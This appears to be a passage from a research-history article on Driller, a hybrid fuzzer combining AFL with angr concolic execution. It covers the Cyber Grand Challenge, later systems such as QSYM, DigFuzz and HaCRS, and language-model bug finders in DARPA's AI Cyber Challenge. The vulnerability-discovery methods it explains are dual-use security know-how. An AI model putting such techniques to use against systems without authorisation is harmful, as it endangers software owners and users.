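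Shellphish lost points by patching, because each new patch took the program offline for a round. The team had set its machine, Mechanical Phish, to patch everything because it expected opponents to exploit about 70 percent of the challenges. The team later calculated that it would have won with 271,506 points if it had patched a program only after attacking it. A machine that connected and did nothing would have scored 255,678, slightly more than Mechanical Phish did.

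Even the attack results do not show how much Driller contributed. The machine also fed AFL inputs from recorded network traffic, including its opponents' attacks, until a bug stopped this after the first 15 rounds. Other components turned crashes into exploits. Shellphish does not report how many of the 40 or so crashes depended on an input from the solver, and nobody ran the same machine with the solver switched off. The other finalists cannot serve as a control group because, according to Phrack, they all used AFL.

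The final did not settle how much a solver improves a fuzzer. In an April 2017 reply to Eagle's recap, the security researcher Dave Aitel (2017) asked whether the improvement was 10 percent or 1 percent. Other teams' figures suggest a larger role for the solver than Driller's do. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley 2018) reports that Mayhem found 67 percent of its bugs by fuzzing and 33 percent by symbolic execution, and that the symbolic engine had often led the fuzzer to the right place first. Trail of Bits traced its crashes in the qualifying event and found that most had gone from the fuzzer to a symbolic engine and back.

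These figures record which tools took part in finding each bug. They don't show whether the fuzzer would have found it anyway, and when both tools run together from the start, both will take part in finding many of the bugs. The Driller experiment included a run with the fuzzer alone, so it answers Aitel's question more directly. Driller crashed 13 percent more programs than the fuzzer alone, on one benchmark and with somewhat more hardware.

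Mechanical Phish also helped Shellphish's human players in the DEF CON hacking contest, which followed the final. It used the inputs they typed while exploring a program as starting points for its own search. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, this often led it to flaws deep in a program that it could not have found alone, and it accounted for more than half of the combined team's finds. The solver had evidently left a good deal of code unreached, and the humans were doing the job that concolic execution does in Driller.

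### The release of the code

When the paper appeared, other researchers could not run Driller. Peter Gutmann complained on the AFL mailing list that it was another paper about a tool its developers would not share. Corbetta answered that angr was already public and that anyone could rebuild Driller with it. The Driller script was closely tied to the team's contest system. Corbetta also conceded that the chance of winning two million dollars that August might have influenced the team.

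Shellphish released the code for its whole machine after the final, and on 25 August 2016 a member of the AFL list pointed out that Driller was now available. When the Phrack article came out in January 2017, no other finalist had published its system.

Getting the code to run was harder. In 2019 a user on the same list described several failed attempts to install it, and another remembered the task as "near-impossible". One of angr's developers recommended a ready-made software image, which the team tested against every change to angr. Even when installed, the released code doesn't reproduce the 2016 experiment exactly, because it uses a different test from the paper's to decide when AFL is stuck.

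## How later researchers tested and changed the design

Later hybrid fuzzers kept Driller's exchange of inputs between a fuzzer and a solver but changed how the solver gets its conditions and which inputs it works on. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* groups Driller with QSYM, a 2018 successor, as the systems that refined the hybrid approach for fuzzers like AFL. The survey treats this work as solid evidence that constraint solving improves a fuzzer, but criticizes hybrid fuzzers for using a narrow kind of knowledge, the conditions along the program's current path.

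### Faster tracing

Yun, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *QSYM* that symbolic execution can be slow even without path explosion or solving, the two causes researchers generally blamed. They had angr follow a single path through a program that computes an MD5 checksum, without solving anything. This took 462 seconds, compared with about a millisecond when the program ran directly on the processor. On the contest programs, Driller spent 70 percent of its tracing time emulating instructions, 27 percent saving snapshots, and 3 percent on everything else, including the solver.

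angr is slow partly because it translates machine code into an intermediate language, VEX. Each machine instruction in the contest programs became 4.69 VEX instructions on average. angr also translates whole basic blocks at a time, so if one instruction in a block uses data from the input, it emulates the entire block. In four common open-source programs, only about 30 percent of the instructions in such blocks needed to be emulated.

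QSYM runs the program on the processor, inserts extra code as it goes, and emulates only the instructions that handle data from the input, without translating them into an intermediate language. Working without an intermediate language took far more programming, because x86 has well over a thousand instructions to interpret. It also tied QSYM to one family of processors, and the first version could not handle floating-point arithmetic on unknown values.

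A snapshot is a saved copy of the program's state at a branch, which lets an engine explore both sides without starting again. Turning snapshots off reduced Driller's code coverage in 76 of the 126 programs and increased it in only 17. But a fuzzer's inputs tend to follow different paths, so a snapshot from one input is little use for the next. Snapshots also separate the program from the real operating system, which forces the engine to model every system call. Linux 2.6 had 337 calls, and angr modelled 22. QSYM traces quickly enough to rerun the program for each input, with the real operating system handling the system calls.

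QSYM, by Yun and colleagues, also solves constraints differently from Driller. Driller solves for the whole path and may rewrite parts of the input unrelated to the branch, while QSYM changes only the relevant bytes. If the conditions on those bytes contradict each other, QSYM solves only the last one, a step called optimistic solving.

The paper's example is `file`, a Unix program that identifies file types. An early test finds that a byte is printable text (0x20 to 0x7e). A later test checks whether the same byte is 0x7f, the first byte of a Linux executable. No value satisfies both conditions, so an engine that enforces both produces no input. QSYM sets the byte to 0x7f anyway, and AFL tests the result.

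Optimistic solving can get past some of the contradictions that stop Driller, but it would not help with the earlier program that counts the letter B, because that program's test leaves no condition to solve.

QSYM reached more new code than Driller in 104 of the 126 contest programs and less in 18. (Yun and colleagues also report five ties, but these counts add up to 127.) Each run lasted five minutes and began with an input already known to crash the program. The tracing engines reportedly ran on one core without a fuzzer. The experiment therefore compares how much code each engine could add to what an input that reached deep into the program already covered. It doesn't show how many programs QSYM would crash without such an input.

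Driller still trailed QSYM on 98 programs when it had 30 minutes and QSYM had five. Driller did best on programs with many branches close together near the start, because snapshots save the most work there.

A second experiment came closer to the test Zalewski had asked for. Yun and colleagues ran QSYM with AFL on 11 applications and libraries that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been testing for months. In three hours on one workstation, they found 13 previously unknown bugs in eight of them. Driller could not handle five of the 11 because angr lacked a system call or modelled it wrongly, a weakness that had not shown up on DECREE. Driller usually produced fewer than ten inputs in half an hour, while QSYM produced hundreds.

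A solver's benefit also depends on the starting inputs. Yun and colleagues ran AFL and QSYM for six hours, with equal numbers of cores, on libpng, a library that reads PNG images. Starting from a file of 256 letter As, AFL got little further than the check at the start of the file. From the same file, QSYM covered more than 20 percent of the code, slightly more than AFL covered when it started from a fifth of a collection of 141 valid images. Good sample files already contain many of the fixed values that a solver would otherwise have to supply.

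### Choosing when and what to trace

In *Send Hardest Problems My Way*, Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2019) kept angr but questioned Driller's rule of using it only when AFL gets stuck. They ran Driller for 12 hours on 118 of the contest programs, and AFL got stuck on 49, but the others also contained checks that could block it. A fuzzer can keep finding new code in one part of a program while a check blocks it from another, and Driller leaves the solver idle while this happens.

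When AFL got stuck, it usually recovered before angr could help. More than 85 percent of the stuck periods lasted less than 100 seconds, while angr took an average of 1,654 seconds to trace one input. Driller also couldn't identify which input led to the check that blocked AFL, so angr had to work through AFL's queue, and it reached only 1,709 of 23,915 inputs. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* is therefore wrong that Driller applies symbolic execution "only to the stalling seed".

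DigFuzz, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, runs the solver from the start and gives it the path that the fuzzer is least likely to take by itself. It treats the fuzzer's runs as random samples and counts how often they take each side of a branch:

```
n = times the fuzzer took this side of the branch
m = times it took the other side

P(branch) = n / (n + m)     if n > 0
P(branch) = 3 / m           if n = 0 and m > 30
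P(path)   = product of P(branch) along the path
```

The second formula is the statistical rule of three. If something has not happened in m trials, its true rate is below 3/m with 95 percent confidence. Suppose 30 percent of runs pass a first branch and then reach a check for a fixed number, and the check has failed all 3,000 times. DigFuzz estimates the probability of passing the check as 3/3,000, or 0.001, and the probability of the whole path as 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003. It ranks every unexplored path this way and traces an input that leads up to the least likely one. The estimates require only counting, so they barely slow the fuzzer.

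DigFuzz estimates how hard a path is for the fuzzer, not for the solver. A branch that no input can take will therefore look extremely difficult, and DigFuzz may waste a long trace on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of the chosen paths will have no solution, and that the hardest path may not lead to a bug.

DigFuzz's developers compared four set-ups in three 12-hour runs. For each program, the hybrids ran two copies of AFL and one of angr, while the AFL-only set-up ran just two copies of AFL. "Random" kept angr running from the start, like DigFuzz, but chose inputs from the queue at random.

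| Result on 118 programs | AFL alone | Driller | Random | DigFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed in at least one run | 73 | 75 | 77 | 81 |
| Crashed in all three runs | 68 | 67 | 68 | 73 |
| Crashes credited to concolic execution, by run | – | 5, 4, 4 | 8, 6, 4 | 12, 11, 9 |
| Coverage gained over AFL alone | – | 3.8% | 11.7% | 18.9% |

The paper's abstract reports that DigFuzz found 12 vulnerabilities against Driller's 5, figures that come from the best of three runs. The gap in total crashes is smaller, 81 against 75, because AFL could have found some of the credited bugs without help. The random set-up accounts for about half of DigFuzz's advantage in coverage, so keeping the solver in constant use mattered about as much as choosing what to run it on.

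The table is also a second test of Driller. In the original experiment, nine extra programs were credited to the solver. Here Driller had two more programs than AFL by one count and one fewer by the other. Zhao and colleagues gave it half the time and fewer fuzzing cores, so this is not an exact repeat, but it suggests the gain of nine depended heavily on the set-up.

On the circuit-testing program NRFIN_00017, AFL got stuck at the third check after 903 seconds, with 94 inputs in the queue. Driller did not find an input that passed the check until 2,590 seconds. The random set-up crashed the program in 1,438 seconds, and DigFuzz crashed it in 691.

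DigFuzz also used angr, which worked poorly on ordinary software. On more than 20 real programs, angr got through an average of less than 10 percent of the branches in a trace before reaching a system call it did not support.

Chen and colleagues' SAVIOR traces inputs in a different order, starting with those whose unexplored branches lead to the most operations that might go wrong, such as additions that could overflow. On eight real programs, it found faults 43.4 percent faster on average than Driller's method. For this comparison, the researchers had to rebuild Driller on another engine because the original could not run many of the programs.

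### Adding people who understand the program

Even with a fast solver and well-chosen inputs, Driller has no information about a program's purpose. It can divert a game to another branch, but it cannot set out to win instead of losing. Shoshitaishvili, Salls and colleagues (2017) took up this problem in *Rise of the HaCRS*, after people had helped Mechanical Phish at DEF CON. The Shellphish researchers among them also described other limits of their own method. Complicated conditions can keep the solver running indefinitely. When a program converts typed digits into a number, it branches on the characters, and those branches can prevent Driller from changing the number for a later test.

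Their system, HaCRS, showed programs to people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them to trigger functions that no earlier input had reached. The helpers needed no knowledge of computer science. They saw examples of earlier sessions and suggested words to type, and HaCRS passed their inputs to AFL. Five computer science students also took part. The researchers compared several combinations on 85 contest programs:

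| Method | Programs crashed, out of 85 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 1 |
| AFL alone | 28 |
| AFL with concolic execution, as in Driller | 36 |
| AFL with people | 48 |
| AFL with both | 56 |

Adding people to the Driller-style system raised the number of bugs found by 55 percent. The people found almost no bugs directly but, like the solver, they got the fuzzer into code it could not reach alone. One program takes pizza orders and expects the crust first, then the cheese, then the toppings. People reached 52 percent of its code, compared with 19 percent for the automated tools. In a calculator program, people typed sensible formulas, and AFL found a crash within an hour by modifying one of them. It found none in the same time when it started from the solver's inputs.

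The researchers had selected the 85 programs for having text that a person could read and type, which favoured the human helpers. On six programs that required technical knowledge and had little everyday meaning, AFL crashed three with the solver's help and only one with people's help. The experiments cost about $2,000 in payments, a small sum for a laboratory, but the method still requires recruiting people for every new program.

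### Language models and the AI Cyber Challenge

Language models can supply some of the same understanding automatically. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (Eslamimehr, 2026) uses a language model to choose promising paths and help the solver. It reports better branch coverage than ordinary concolic testing on synthetic programs and financial software. *Cottontail* (2025) applies a language model to concolic execution for programs that need highly structured input.

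DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested language models on a much larger scale. In the August 2025 final, seven systems had about 143 hours to find and patch flaws in 53 C and Java projects drawn from real open-source software. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code of all seven systems. Many of these researchers belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta, including Taesoo Kim, who directed the study and had also worked on QSYM.

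All seven systems ran several fuzzers in parallel, but only Team Atlanta's used concolic execution. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the team's report, says it added a hybrid fuzzer to explore code behind tight and complex conditions. For C, the team built on SymCC, which compiles symbolic tracing into the program, and for Java it wrote a new engine. Functions in external libraries remained a problem because the tracing code did not cover them. Team Atlanta's *Jazzer+LibAFL* describes the general aim as balancing ambitious strategies with proven techniques like fuzzing.

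Shellphish entered ARTIPHISHELL, a system built by researchers from UC Santa Barbara, Arizona State and Purdue, according to the ACTION AI Institute. It had 53 components, and Zhang and colleagues found no concolic execution among its bug-finding techniques. Similarly, the Shellphish bug finders listed by OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, include fuzzers and a grammar tool but none labeled concolic.

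Shellphish's ARTIPHISHELL used a language model to do the job that angr does in Driller. The model picked out code that the fuzzers had failed to reach and wrote inputs for it. Three other finalists, including Team Atlanta, also used language models this way. Shellphish's model also added annotations to a program's source code that gave the fuzzer feedback on more than the branches taken. This partly provides the richer record of program state that Driller's developers had wanted.

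Zhang and colleagues ran parallel fuzzers without this help on the contest's 63 known flaws, with 16 cores and up to six hours for each test program. The fuzzers found 34 of the flaws over three runs. Six of the seven competing systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the fuzzers had missed. Reaching some of these required URL-encoded or compressed data, and Yun and colleagues had found decompression code too complex for a solver. Producing such input is easier for a language model, which usually wrote a short Python program to do it. The program can call a compression library instead of working backwards through the algorithm.

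Zhang and colleagues credit most of the improvement to language models, partly because three of the successful teams had added little else to basic fuzzing. They did not run the systems with individual parts switched off, so the evidence is indirect. The systems were still weak at exact calculation, and none found the flaws that lay behind AES encryption or a chain of bit operations, where a model's small errors add up.

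Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points and Shellphish came fifth with 135.9. These final scores are weak evidence about concolic execution, because Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences between teams to whether their systems kept running. Shellphish, for instance, had set its language-model budget incorrectly.

Some designs reversed Driller's order, in which fuzzing came first. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) describes one that starts conventional fuzzing only after the AI methods have failed. Another finalist, Theori, built a system that uses the language model's failed attempts as starting inputs for a fuzzer.

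General models have since become much better at finding and repairing bugs. Zhang and colleagues cite striking results from early 2026 by models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and expect future systems to need fewer specialised parts. They still recommend pairing the models with conventional tools, because a model can report a flaw that doesn't exist or give different answers on different runs.
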